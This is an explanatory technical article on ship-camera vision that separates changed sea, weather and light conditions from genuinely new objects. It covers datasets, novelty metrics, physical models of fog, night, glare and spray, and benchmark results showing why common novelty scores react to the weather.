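# Telling changed sea, weather and light from new objects in ship cameras

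## What is the difference between a changed scene and a new object?

Ships and uncrewed boats carry cameras so that software can find other vessels and hazards in the images. The software learns to do this from labelled photographs, which cover a limited range of objects, weather, light and places. At sea, it receives images that differ from those photographs for one of two reasons. The scene may have changed, so that familiar objects look different in fog, at night or off a new coast. The image may instead show a kind of object that the training photographs didn't include.

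A fishing boat in fog is an example of a changed scene. Suppose the training photographs showed thousands of fishing boats, all in good visibility. In fog, the boat is a grey smudge without sharp edges, but the system should still treat it as a fishing boat. A shipping container adrift on a clear morning is an example of a new object. The light, water and horizon look as they did in training, but the container is not one of the things the software learned to name. Ships lost an estimated 1,478 containers in 2025, up from 576 in 2024, according to the World Shipping Council (2026), the trade body of the container lines. With some 280 million carried, losses are rare enough that a large photograph collection could contain no drifting containers. A system that cannot distinguish a changed scene from a new object will either report a new object whenever there is fog or dismiss a real container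 as an effect of bad weather.

### Camera, detector, segmentation and monitor

In their review of ship vision, *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) explain that ordinary visible-light cameras give detailed colour images at a modest price, but that rain, snow, haze, darkness and glare degrade them. Two types of neural network commonly process these images.

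A detector draws a box around each object and gives it a class from a fixed list, with a confidence value. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) pointed out that training teaches a detector to treat everything unlabelled as background. Even so, detectors often assign unknown objects to one of the known classes with high confidence. If containers are not on the list, a drifting container may therefore get no box, or a box marked "cargo ship".

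A segmentation network instead labels every pixel, at sea usually as water, sky or obstacle. According to *MULTIAQUA* (Muhovič and Perš, 2025), maritime researchers moved towards segmentation because detectors covered only known classes, while a general "obstacle" label spared them from modelling each class separately. Segmentation networks can also deal with shorelines and piers, which detectors cannot, according to Žust, Perš and Kristan in *LaRS*, a collection of over 4,000 labelled frames from lakes, rivers and seas.

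A monitor may run beside either network. In general, a safety monitor checks whether some safety property still holds and triggers a corrective action if it does not (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*). The monitors discussed here compute a novelty score, which should rise as the input becomes less familiar, and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. A whole-frame monitor gives one score to an entire image or batch of images, while an object-level monitor scores single regions or detections within an image. A false alarm is an alert for a novel object when none is present, and a missed novelty is a novel object that raises no alert.

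### The two changes in words and in symbols

Let X stand for an image and Y for its correct label. P(X) is the distribution of images in training, roughly how often each sort of image occurs, and P′(X) is the distribution at sea. Covariate shift is a change in how the images look while the kinds of things in them stay the same:

P′(X) ≠ P(X), but P′(Y | X) = P(Y | X), with the same set of labels.

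*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) still states it in this form. The second half means that the rule connecting images to labels has not changed, so a foggy fishing boat keeps the label "fishing boat". This is an idealisation, because in thick enough fog no rule can identify the object from the pixels.

Semantic novelty is the presence of a kind of object that training did not cover. The label set then has to grow, from {fishing boat, ferry, …} to {fishing boat, ferry, …, container}.

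*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) represents an image as x = f(s, c), where s is its semantic content (what is there) and c is its covariate content (how it looks). The label is y = g(s), which depends only on s. The boat in fog is a changed scene, f(s, c′), with a known s and an unfamiliar c′. The container on a clear day is a new object, f(s′, c).

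A changed scene and a new object both shift the distribution of images, P(X), so a monitor that measures only how unusual an image is cannot tell which has happened. Most of the practical trouble comes from this. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes and formally defines semantic shift as a change in P(Y | X) with P(X) held fixed. That definition does not fit a camera very well, because a new object such as a container puts pixels into the image that no training photograph contained. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) is closer to the situation at sea, since it notes that a shift in the labels naturally brings a shift in P(X).

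Authors agree fairly well on what "covariate shift" means but hardly at all on "semantic shift". *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses "concept shift" and "semantic shift" interchangeably for the arrival of new classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides semantic shift into "label shift", where a new class appears, and "concept shift", where the meaning of an existing label changes, for example if annotators began to label large fishing boats as cargo ships. Ferreira and colleagues call new classes "novelty" and use "semantic shift" only for known classes with odd attributes, such as an overturned truck.

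From here on, "semantic novelty" refers only to novel objects, meaning objects that belong to no known class. A capsized fishing boat therefore counts as covariate shift, because its class is known, even though a watch officer would certainly want to hear about it. "Out-of-distribution" (OOD) means unlike the training data in any respect, so it covers both covariate shift and semantic novelty, although much of the literature uses it only for new classes.

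### What a good system would do in each case

Objects and conditions can each be familiar or not, which gives four combinations.

| | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Known object | Fishing boat, clear day: detect and name it; no alert | Fishing boat, fog: still detect and name it; report that conditions have changed; no new-object alert |
| Novel object | Drifting container, clear day: flag that region as an unlisted object; force no ship label onto it | Drifting container, fog: flag the object and report the conditions, as two separate messages |

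The top right cell contains two conflicting goals. Wang and colleagues want a classifier to stay accurate under covariate shift, but they also want the system to detect the shift, because accuracy falls in practice. Their example is a car with a vision network trained on daytime images. It needs one detector to flag a bicycle as an unknown concept and another to flag nightfall, when the categories are familiar but the network makes more errors.

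A ship's response to fog should depend on its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a function is designed to work. Hodge and colleagues stress that the ODD and the training data seldom cover the same conditions. If fog is inside the ODD but scarce in the training photographs, the developers need to add more photographs of it. If fog is outside the ODD, the system's safety claims no longer hold, and it should slow the ship or hand over to a person.

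The grid seems worth keeping for a ship's system because changed scenes and new objects need different remedies. Noise reduction or a backup sensor may recover the right label for a boat in fog. A container has no right label on the list, so the response cannot depend on getting a better guess from the same network. Ferreira and colleagues keep the causes apart in their survey for this reason. They also give some support to the view that a monitor need only catch wrong outputs, whatever their cause. They would judge a monitor by the mistakes it catches, because not all OOD data are dangerous and not all familiar data are safe.

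The distinction between a changed scene and a new object is blurred. Long and colleagues compare asking when an image becomes novel to the puzzle of how many grains one can take from a heap before it stops being a heap. They graded test images by eight levels of semantic and eight levels of covariate distance from the training set, instead of sorting them into in-distribution and out-of-distribution. A fishing boat of foreign build, a fishing boat converted for diving and a floating work platform would likewise sit at increasing distances from "fishing boat", with no natural cutoff.

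### Novelty depends on the label list

An object is novel only relative to the classes that someone chose to label, and that choice varies a good deal between maritime datasets. Trinh, Mercelis and Anwar (2024) reviewed 38 of these datasets in *A comprehensive review of datasets and deep learning techniques for vision*, and the ones made for object detection have between 1 and 14 classes.

Whether an object is new to a detector depends on the classes in its training data. *KOLOMVERSE* (Nanda, Cho and colleagues, 2022) compares the class lists of several datasets. SeaShips has six classes, all of them vessels: fishing boats, passenger ships, container ships, ore carriers, bulk carriers and general cargo ships. A kayak is therefore new to a detector trained on SeaShips. The Singapore Maritime Dataset, however, has a "kayak" class. *GLSD* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a ship database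 with 13 types, including "canoe", and whether a kayak belongs in that class depends on the annotation rules.

The five things below show how far the answer moves between the SeaShips list and the usual segmentation list.

| In the image | Six ship types | Water, sky, obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Kayak | Novel object | Obstacle: known class, perhaps an unfamiliar look |
| Whale | Novel object | Obstacle: known class, perhaps an unfamiliar look |
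| Sea ice | A floe is a novel object; a closed sheet is changed background | A thick floe is an obstacle; thin ice has no clear label |
| Whitecap | Background; covariate shift if the training seas were calm | Water; covariate shift if the training seas were calm |
| Strange harbour wall | Background; covariate shift | Obstacle; covariate shift |

The second list puts almost everything in a known class, but a network can still fail on unfamiliar objects. A network that learned "obstacle" only from boats, buoys and piers still has to recognise a whale's back as one. If it labels the whale as water, the fault counts as a segmentation error rather than a missed novelty, but the danger of hitting the whale is the same. With the short list, the system does not need to identify the object, only to detect it as an obstacle. Accordingly, Žust and colleagues regard giving an obstacle the wrong type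 as less serious than failing to detect it.

Catch-all classes have a similar effect. *ABOShips* (2021) has a "miscellaneous" label for birds and unidentified floating things, and LaRS has an "other" class, which holds 5% of its labelled moving obstacles. A drifting container counts as known under both lists, even though it may not resemble any of the examples from which a network learned the class.

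Sea ice can be an object, a surface or both within one frame, and a coastline raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. For KOLOMVERSE, Nanda and colleagues discarded frames that held only sea and islands, because these contained none of their five classes. One of the five is "lighthouse", so an island is background but a lighthouse on it is an object. LaRS labels the shore itself as a "static obstacle". Under either list, a coast that the ship has never visited is a covariate shift, because it looks new but needs no new class. If a list instead separated shores into beach, rock and quay, an ice cliff on that coast would be semantic novelty, because the list would have no class for it. Long and colleagues met this problem in a general image collection that has "beach" and "snow" among its classes, where other datasets would treat both as background.

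A network cannot settle such questions from the images. Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024), in *Open-set object detection*, complain that research on unknown objects often leaves open whether trees and buildings are unknown objects or background, which makes consistent evaluation impossible. Working with road images, they define broad families of objects beforehand and count as unknown only the members of those families that are not already listed. If the family at sea were "anything afloat that a hull could strike", it would include a container, kayak, whale or ice floe, but not a whitecap or harbour wall. They also separate objects that never occur in the training images from objects that occur there without a label. The second case is probably worse for detecting kayaks, because the detector has learned from real kayaks to treat them as background.

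### Three measures

Most results on novelty come as one of three numbers.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen novel example gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. If two novel containers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three familiar boats score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the container scores higher in five of the six container–boat pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. The AUROC also depends on which familiar examples are used. If a fourth boat, in fog, scores 0.8, the container scores higher in only six of the eight pairs, and the AUROC falls to 75% even though the containers' scores are unchanged.

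FPR95 is the share of familiar examples that the monitor flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the novel ones. If a test has 100 novel containers and 1,000 familiar boats, and the threshold that catches 95 containers also flags 300 boats, the FPR95 is 30%. A lower FPR95 is better. Hodge and colleagues recommend writing a monitor's requirements as a stated false positive rate at a stated true positive rate, rather than asking for robustness in general.

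Some papers treat familiar examples as the positive class, as Yang and colleagues do when they explain these curves. If the score is reversed too, AUROC stays the same, but FPR95 becomes the share of novel examples wrongly accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. Two published FPR95 values may therefore not be comparable.

Average precision (AP) applies to detectors, which have to find an object before it can be judged novel. To calculate AP, one ranks the detector's boxes by confidence, works out at each correct box what share of the boxes so far were correct, and averages those shares. Suppose the test images hold two containers and the detector returns three boxes, ranked as a container, a whitecap and the other container. The shares at the two correct boxes are 1/1 and 2/3, so the AP is 83 on a scale of 100. A third container that the detector missed would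 count as zero and lower the AP to 56. FPR95 would not reflect that miss because, as Ammar and colleagues point out, it covers only objects that the detector has already found. AP for unknown objects does not distinguish a failure to find objects from a failure to recognize them as unknown, so a detector that boxes every container perfectly but calls each one a cargo ship scores zero, just like a detector that finds nothing.

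## What do fog, rain, night, glare, swell and a new coast do to the image?

These conditions all cause covariate shift, but they affect different parts of the image. Fog greys the whole frame, so software could detect it from the frame's average contrast. Sun glitter puts small bright shapes on the water, some of which look like objects.

Many of the figures on how much image degradation harms detectors come from one benchmark. In *Enhancing the dependability of autonomous surface vehicles through robustness benchmarking*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on clean images and tested them on copies degraded in 25 ways, each at five strengths. The images came from SeaShips, the Singapore Maritime Dataset (SMD) and SSAVE, a small collection from Belgian waterways. They scored each detector by the share of its clean-image mAP50 that it kept, averaged over the five strengths.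 mAP50 is the average precision averaged over classes, where a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least 50%. The table gives the scores of YOLOv8n, the smallest version of a popular fast detector.

| Synthetic change | SeaShips | SMD | SSAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 95% | 90% | 78% |
| Low contrast | 57% | 53% | 45% |
| Rain streaks | 78% | 63% | 89% |
| Snow | 59% | 45% | 76% |
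| Sun glare | 96% | 94% | 93% |
| Motion blur | 98% | 96% | 87% |
| Drops on the lens | 98% | 84% | 93% |
| Low contrast with drops | 41% | 24% | 32% |

The researchers chose how strongly to apply each effect, so a gap between two rows partly reflects that choice. Larger detectors generally lost less. The largest YOLOv8 model kept 75% of its score in snow on SeaShips, while the smallest kept 59%.

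### Fog

Fog droplets block some of the light coming from an object and scatter daylight into the lens. Liu and colleagues give the usual equation for this, known as Koschmieder's law:

g = f·t + A(1 − t)

Here f is the brightness a pixel would have in clear air, g is the brightness the camera records, A is the brightness of the fog itself, and t is the transmission, the fraction of the object's light that gets through. Over a distance d, t = exp(−βd), where β is larger in denser fog. If visibility V is the distance at which 5% of the light gets through, then exp(−βV) = 0.05, so β ≈ 3/V.

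Suppose a ship 1 km away has a dark hull of brightness f = 0.2 in fog of brightness A = 0.8, where 0 is black and 1 is white.

| Visibility | Transmission t | Recorded brightness of hull | Difference from fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 2 km | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 1 km | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.03 |

In the last row, the hull differs from the fog by about 8 of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image. In the same fog, the transmission for a buoy 100 m away is still 0.74. Fog therefore changes the whole frame but hides distant ships and the horizon first. It usually thickens over minutes or hours, although a ship can enter a fog bank faster than that.

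Fog can also occasionally produce a false obstacle. *Fast image-based obstacle detection from unmanned surface vehicles* (Kristan, Sulić Kenk and colleagues, 2015) shows a scene in which the sea blurs into the sky. The paper's method placed the water's edge too low and labelled some of the water as an obstacle.

The 95% score for fog on SeaShips is probably too optimistic, because the photographs come without distances and so the synthetic fog cannot hide far ships more than near ones. Lowering the contrast may be a better guide to what happens to a distant ship, because it pulls all the pixels towards one grey. It reduced the detector's score by 43%. Detectors trained on SMD handled synthetic fog better than those trained on SSAVE, and Wang and colleagues think this is because SMD includes some real fog.

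### Night

Liu and colleagues give two models of low light. The first is g = r·l, where r is how much light a surface reflects and l is how much falls on it. The second is g = f^γ + n, where a γ above 1 darkens the image and n is sensor noise. With γ = 3, a hull with brightness 0.2 drops to 0.008, and the water around it drops from 0.3 to 0.027. The difference between them shrinks from 0.1 to 0.019, and noise of a similar size can hide it.

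Neither formula adds lamps, which are often the brightest things in a night image. In the dark, an unlit boat disappears, a lit ship shows up as a few bright points, and street lamps leave long streaks on the water that can resemble objects.

Muhovič and Perš trained a segmentation network on colour images taken by day and tested it on a river at night. They measured mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the pixels shared by the predicted and true regions by the pixels in either, then averages over classes. The network scored 94.3 by day but 38.2 at night, when it scored only 11.9 for moving obstacles. Three of the five daytime recordings came from the same river, so darkness probably explains most of the fall. However, the test used only 200 frames from a single outing.

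Extra sensors reduce the loss but don't remove it. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest on the same images in which entrants could also use thermal images and laser ranging. The winner's score still fell from 93.3 by day to 70.9 at night, and its score on moving obstacles fell from 78.8 to 35.4.

### Rain and snow

For rain, Liu and colleagues add a layer of bright streaks R to the clean image f, giving g = f + R. For snow, they use g = f(1 − S) + M·S, where S is a mask showing where the flakes are and M is their colour. Where S is 1, the flake completely replaces the pixel. This may partly explain why snow reduced YOLOv8n's performance more than rain did in all three collections, though the chosen strengths of the simulated rain and snow also matter.

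Rain and snow can start within minutes and affect the whole frame, but each streak or flake has moved by the next image. They break up outlines and hide small objects more often than they look like one.

Several kinds of bad weather can also occur at once. Liu and colleagues model this by darkening the image, then adding rain or snow, then haze. The combined harm is hard to predict from the separate effects. On SeaShips, YOLOv8n kept 57% of its score at low contrast and 98.3% with drops on the lens. If these effects simply multiplied, it would have kept 56% with both, but it kept only 40.5%. With rain and fog together, it kept about 75%, almost exactly what multiplying the separate effects predicts. Testing one condition at a time can therefore make a detector look safer than it is.

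### Foam and sun glitter

Wind produces whitecaps, the patches of foam left by breaking waves. Goddijn Murphy et al. (2011) give a fit for the percentage of the sea surface that they cover, W, at wind speeds U between 3.7 and 11.25 m/s, measured 10 m above the sea:

W = 0.00318 (U − 3.70)³

This gives whitecap coverage of 0.007% at a wind speed of 5 m/s, 0.25% at 8 m/s and 0.8% at 10 m/s. These values are rough. *Comparing estimates of whitecap coverage from a spectral wave model* (Callaghan, Bidlot and colleagues) notes that measurements at one wind speed typically scatter by a factor of ten, because coverage also depends on the state of the waves.

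Even 0.8% is a lot of foam for a detector. If water fills 500,000 pixels of a frame, the foam covers 4,000 of them. The median buoy or other navigational object covers about 154 pixels in the thermal images used for another of the contests that Kiefer and colleagues describe, so the foam could make about 26 patches of that size. A low camera views the waves from the side, so the share of foam pixels in its images will differ. Each whitecap lasts a few seconds and can look like a buoy or a swimmer, and the waves around it can hide a real one.

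Sun glitter comes from small tilted parts of the sea surface that act as mirrors. Cox and Munk (1954) photographed it from the air near Hawaii in winds of 1 to 14 m/s and found that the mean square slope of the surface rises in a straight line with wind speed. Mobley (2015) gives the relation as

σ² = 0.003 + 0.00512 U

with U now measured 12.5 m above the sea. The typical slope, σ, is 0.12 (about 7°) at 2 m/s and 0.23 (about 13°) at 10 m/s. Tilting a mirror by 1° can turn the reflected ray by 2°, so a rougher sea sends sunlight to the camera from a wider area. According to Breon and Henriot (2006), the slopes also spread more widely along the wind than across it, so the shape of the glitter patch depends on the wind's direction as well.

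The patch of sun glare on the water stays roughly below the sun, but the glints inside it flash on and off within a fraction of a second and can look like small objects. The glare can also hide real objects. Muhovič and Perš found that it could cover even large ones so completely that annotators needed earlier or later frames, or another sensor, to label them.

Kristan and colleagues counted false detections in two obstacle-free videos shot towards the sun. Their own method made none outside the sun's glitter. With the glitter included, it made 0.134 per frame, or about one every seven frames. Including the glitter raised a rival method's rate from 0.010 to 0.919 per frame. Both methods are over a decade old and grouped pixels largely by colour and position, so current networks may well do better.

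In the 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues simulated sun glare by painting a glow with four spikes at the top edge of a ship's box. They added no glints to the water, so the high scores for glare provide little evidence about the effect of glitter.

### Reflections on calm water

Calm water has little foam, but it can reflect an upside-down image of each boat. Yalcin and Ekenel (2024) isolated the effect of these reflections on detectors in *Impact of Surface Reflections in Maritime Obstacle Detection*. They collected 152 photographs of boats with strong reflections, made a second set with the reflections painted out, and ran eight detectors on both.

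The seven convolutional detectors scored between 1.2 and 9.6 points lower in mean average precision when the reflections were left in. Some boxes enclosed only a reflection, and others extended down to include both a boat and its reflection. With Faster R-CNN, a standard two-stage detector, painting out the reflections raised the number of correctly detected boats from 390 to 404 at a required overlap of 50%, and from 169 to 244 at 75%. So for this detector, much of the harm came from badly placed boxes, which matter on a ship because software may use the bottom of a box to estimate distance.

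The eighth detector, a transformer called Co-DETR, scored 1.8 points higher with the reflections left in. Yalcin and Ekenel suspect that painting out the reflections caused this, since it sometimes extended a boat downwards. Co-DETR still produced 11.9% fewer false boxes without reflections.

Even after further training on the maritime images in LaRS, Faster R-CNN still gained 4 points when the reflections were removed. The photographs were chosen for their strong reflections, so the losses on open water should usually be smaller. In an earlier contest that Yalcin and Ekenel cite, F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of obstacles found, fell from 80% in moderately reflective scenes to below 40% in highly reflective ones. Those scenes may have differed in other ways, so the paired test is better evidence that reflections caused the losses. Filters can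 remove some of the false boxes after detection.

### Roll, pitch and spray

Swell tilts the hull, and the camera tilts with it. If the camera faces forward, roll tilts the horizon and pitch moves it up or down. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, a roll of 5° puts one end of the horizon 168 pixels higher than the other. With a 60° field of view, a pitch of 5° moves the horizon by about 145 pixels. These shifts happen within seconds. Objects keep their shape, but they appear at unfamiliar angles and in places where the training images may have shown only sky. They can also leave the frame or drop behind a wave.

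Software can correct for some of this motion. Kiefer and colleagues describe a contest in matching buoys to chart marks, in which the winning entry first estimates the skyline to compensate for roll. In the thermal contest, one team discarded detections of navigational objects above the skyline and gained 1.2 points of average precision. The 2026 benchmark has no tilted horizons, but it does include motion blur, which did little harm on SeaShips.

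Spray leaves drops on the lens or its window. Wang and colleagues modelled each drop as a small dome of water and traced light through it. The drop bends the light, so the pixels it covers show another part of the scene, often with a dark rim. Drops can leave salt when they dry. In *Leveraging synthetic imagery for collision-at-sea avoidance*, Ward, Harguess and Corelli (2019) included spray and salt in a million computer-generated ship images but did not measure the harm from each. A drop or stain can hide an object or look like one, but unlike an object it stays at the same pixels when the ship turns.

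Costa de Oliveira, Carrillo-Perez and colleagues (2023) tested larger blockages in *Integrity Assessment of Maritime Object Detection Impacted by Partial Camera Obstruction*. In 200 images from a fixed harbour camera, they covered between 20% and 90% of each ship's bounding box with a blurred patch. The mean F1 fell almost in a straight line, from about 0.9 with no patch to 0.1. The detector most often reported false ships or the wrong ship type when the patch covered 50% to 60% of the box. With larger patches, it increasingly detected nothing.

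At around 60% coverage, even correct detections had confidence values like those of detections with the wrong ship type in clear images. A dirty lens can therefore cause the software to give a familiar ship a low confidence value. Because the percentages refer to the ship's box, a small stain could hide a distant ship but barely affect a near one.

### A new coast

A new coast mainly changes the band between water and sky, usually over minutes or hours as the ship moves along it. A rock or a white house can resemble a boat, and a dark hull can lose its outline against a dark shore. Kristan and colleagues show a case where their method merged several closely spaced obstacles into the water's edge.

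There is little direct evidence on how much a new location harms maritime detectors. Muhovič and Perš divided their images so that others could train on one river and test on a lake and the sea, but they published results only for day and night. When Yalcin and Ekenel trained Faster R-CNN further on LaRS, its mean average precision on their own photographs fell from 23.1 to 20.5. They attributed the drop to differences between the scenes, but image quality also differed, so it cannot be attributed to location alone.

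Fixed structures are also hard for people to label. In the thermal contest, one team found inconsistent labels for wind turbines in the supplied data. Correcting them raised average precision by 2.7 points, which Kiefer and colleagues call the largest gain from any single technique in that contest.

### Whole-frame changes and object-like patches

A frame statistic is a number computed from all the pixels in an image, such as average brightness or contrast. Nightfall shifts these numbers a lot because it alters almost every pixel. But if a 154-pixel patch brightens by 0.5 in a frame of one million pixels, the average brightness rises by less than 0.0001. Many whitecaps together may still show that the wind has risen, but we can't use the statistic to tell whether one white patch is foam or a buoy.

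The table applies this to each condition. The times are approximate.

| Condition | Part of the image | Speed of change | Effect on objects | Can a frame statistic reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Whole frame, most at long range | Minutes to hours | Mostly erases | Yes, if dense |
| Night | Whole frame, plus lamps | Tens of minutes | Erases; lamps imitate | Darkness yes, single lamps no |
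| Rain and snow | Whole frame | Minutes to set in; streaks change every frame | Mostly erase | Yes, if heavy |
| Roll and pitch | Whole frame moves | Seconds | Move, blur or briefly hide | Yes, from the horizon's position; average brightness may miss it |
| Drops and salt on the lens | Fixed patches | Sudden, then lasting | Erase and imitate | Only if they cover much of the lens |
| Sun glitter | Patch below the sun | Fractions of a second | Imitates and erases | Strong glare yes, single glints no |
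| Whitecaps | Scattered patches | Seconds | Imitate; waves erase | Rough sea perhaps, single patches no |
| Reflections | Patches below objects | Last while the water is calm | Imitate and stretch boxes | No |
| New coast | Band above the water | Minutes to hours | Imitates and erases | New scenery perhaps, single rocks no |

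## Why do common novelty scores react to the weather?

None of the common novelty scores has separate terms for objects and conditions, so a score can change when only the weather is new. It usually rises, which causes false alarms, but some scores fall in fog, which could hide a new object.

### The main scores

Researchers developed most of these scores for classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, but a detector can apply several of them to each box. Let x be the image. The last layer but one of the network turns x into a list of numbers, a, known as its features. The final layer then computes a raw number zᵢ, the logit, for each known class i. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

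pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In each row of the table, a higher value means a less familiar image.

| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | 1 − maxᵢ pᵢ | How unsure the network is about which known class fits |
| Energy | −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) | How weakly the image supports the known classes taken together |
| Mahalanobis distance | minᵢ (a − μᵢ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (a − μᵢ) | How far the features lie from the nearest class average, relative to their usual spread |
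| Nearest-neighbour distance | ‖a − aₖ‖ | How far the features lie from those of the k-th closest training image |
| Likelihood | −log p(x) | How improbable the image is under a model of the training images |
| Reconstruction error | ‖x − x̂‖² | How badly a network that learned to copy the training images copies this one |

Here μᵢ is the average of the features for class i, C is the covariance matrix, which measures how much the features vary around those averages, and x̂ is the network's copy of the image.

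### How fog raises the first four scores

Suppose a classifier sorts objects into fishing boats, ferries and cargo ships. In clear air, it gives a fishing boat logits of 8, 3 and 2, and a drifting container logits of 3, 2.5 and 1. Fog multiplies the boat's contrast with its surroundings by the transmission t. In a simplified network without constant terms, the logits would shrink by the same factor. The table uses the transmissions worked out earlier for a ship 1 km away.

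| Image | t | Logits | MSP score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat, clear air | 1 | 8, 3, 2 | 0.01 | −8.0 |
| Boat, visibility 10 km | 0.74 | 5.9, 2.2, 1.5 | 0.04 | −6.0 |
| Boat, visibility 2 km | 0.22 | 1.8, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.38 | −2.2 |
| Boat, visibility 1 km | 0.05 | 0.4, 0.15, 0.1 | 0.60 | −1.3 |
| Container, clear air | 1 | 3, 2.5, 1 | 0.43 | −3.6 |

At a visibility of 2 km, the boat already has a higher energy score than the container, so any threshold that flags the container also flags the boat. MSP still ranks the two correctly by a small margin, but at 1 km it ranks them wrongly too. Energy is more sensitive here because it depends on the overall size of the logits, whereas MSP depends only on the gaps between them. Real networks have constant terms, so their logits fall less regularly than in this example.

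Blurring part of a ship also lowered the confidence of correct detections in the harbour-camera test by Costa de Oliveira and colleagues, but that test did not include weather or novel objects.

Mahalanobis distance has a different weakness, because dividing by the usual spread gives great weight to features that hardly varied in training. Suppose two features vary independently, one tracking haze and the other hull shape. If all the training photographs show good visibility, the haze feature may have a standard deviation of only 0.1, against 1 for hull shape. Fog that moves the haze feature by 0.5 then adds (0.5/0.1)² = 25 to the score, while a container that moves the hull feature by 3 adds only 9.

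With nearest-neighbour distance, a boat in fog scores highly because no training photograph resembles it. Adding a few foggy photographs may not lower the score, which is the distance to the k-th nearest training photograph. If k is 50 and only ten training photographs are foggy, the fiftieth nearest must be a clear one.

### Tests with familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions

For years the standard tests missed this problem because they either left out images of familiar objects in changed conditions or counted them as novel. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, added these images and counted them as familiar. To do well on their tests, a score must rate images of new classes as more novel than both ordinary and altered images of known classes.

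In one of their three benchmarks, a network learned handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The hardest novel images were letters and clothing on similar plain backgrounds. When the familiar test images were other MNIST digits, energy had an AUROC of 99.5%. The researchers then added digits from photographs of house numbers and from a second handwriting collection. Energy's AUROC fell to 31.6%, far below guessing, and MSP's fell from 96.1% to 36.1%. The added digits made up 78% of the familiar images, which implies that energy scored a novel image as more novel than an added digit only about 12% of the time. With the threshold set to accept 95% of all the digits, energy also accepted 99.98% of the letters and clothes.

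Another score used only the means and standard deviations of the first layer's outputs, which describe contrast and texture but very little of what an image shows. On the original MNIST test, this score reached 99.8%, better than any of the established methods. A monitor can therefore do almost perfectly on a standard test without recognising the objects.

The digits are an extreme case, since house-number photographs look nothing like MNIST. In a second benchmark, with small photographs of ten kinds of object including ships, energy scored 65.9% and MSP 71.6% on the harder novel classes once the familiar set included altered images. The researchers proposed estimating how familiar the late features are and subtracting how familiar the first-layer statistics are, so that style cancels out. This scored 88.5% on the digits but only 75.7% on the objects. The subtraction assumes content and style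 vary independently, but at sea they often won't, for instance if most ferry photographs come from one harbour.

Larger photographs gave a similar result. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its full-spectrum test kept the same novel images but added three sets of images from familiar classes to the ordinary test images: photographs with synthetic damage such as blur and fog, artistic renderings, and newly collected ordinary photographs. On the harder novel classes, most methods lost more than 10 points of AUROC. MSP dropped from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, which first sorts images into broad groups of classes, lost the least, dropping from 72.9% to 66.2%. Part of the reason its loss was smaller than MSP's is that it started from a lower score.

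The novel images in those results may also differ in style from the training photographs. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to remove that difference. They took 31,807 images in 637 new classes from the larger collection that ImageNet-1K came from, and spent about 26 hours removing ambiguous classes and mislabelled images by hand. They measured how well each score ranked these new classes above ordinary photographs of the known classes, and above three sets of altered images: damaged photographs, artistic renderings and sketches. The table gives AUROC, averaged over 13 networks, for all but the renderings.

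| Score | New classes against ordinary photographs | Against damaged photographs | Against sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8% | 55.5% | 46.4% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 51.5% | 39.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.8% | 43.6% | 30.7% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 59.3% | 39.7% | 26.3% |

The two distance scores rated a damaged photograph of a known class as more novel than a new class more than half the time. MSP, the oldest and simplest of the nine methods compared, performed best on all three sets of altered images. Even when the photographs were unaltered, no method beat it by as much as 1 point, so the newer methods were more sensitive to appearance but hardly any better at recognising new classes.

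A change much milder than fog can shift a novelty score. The same team zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, and the network still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence. Before the zoom, the photograph ranked as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images on the energy score. Afterwards, this fell to 83.7%, and to about 61% on two newer scores. This is only one photograph, but any vessel approaching a ship's camera grows in the image in much the same way.

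Even networks with random weights react to image quality. Such a network has not been trained, so its scores should not separate one group of images from another, and every AUROC should be near 50%. In tests, the new classes did score about 50%, but heavily blurred photographs came out as novel and noisy ones as familiar. Part of the reaction must therefore come from the structure of the network and the scoring formula, and more training photographs alone may not remove it.

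Work since then has mostly adjusted the features before computing the energy. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) sort an image's features by size and replace each with the average value at that rank in the training images. With ViT-B/16, a transformer network trained on ImageNet, this raised energy's AUROC from 72.4% to 81.5%. Such improvements don't reliably carry over from one network to another. A rival method, SCALE, raised energy's AUROC from 84.0% to 90.4% with an older network, ResNet-50, but lowered it from 72.4% to 68.6% with the transformer.

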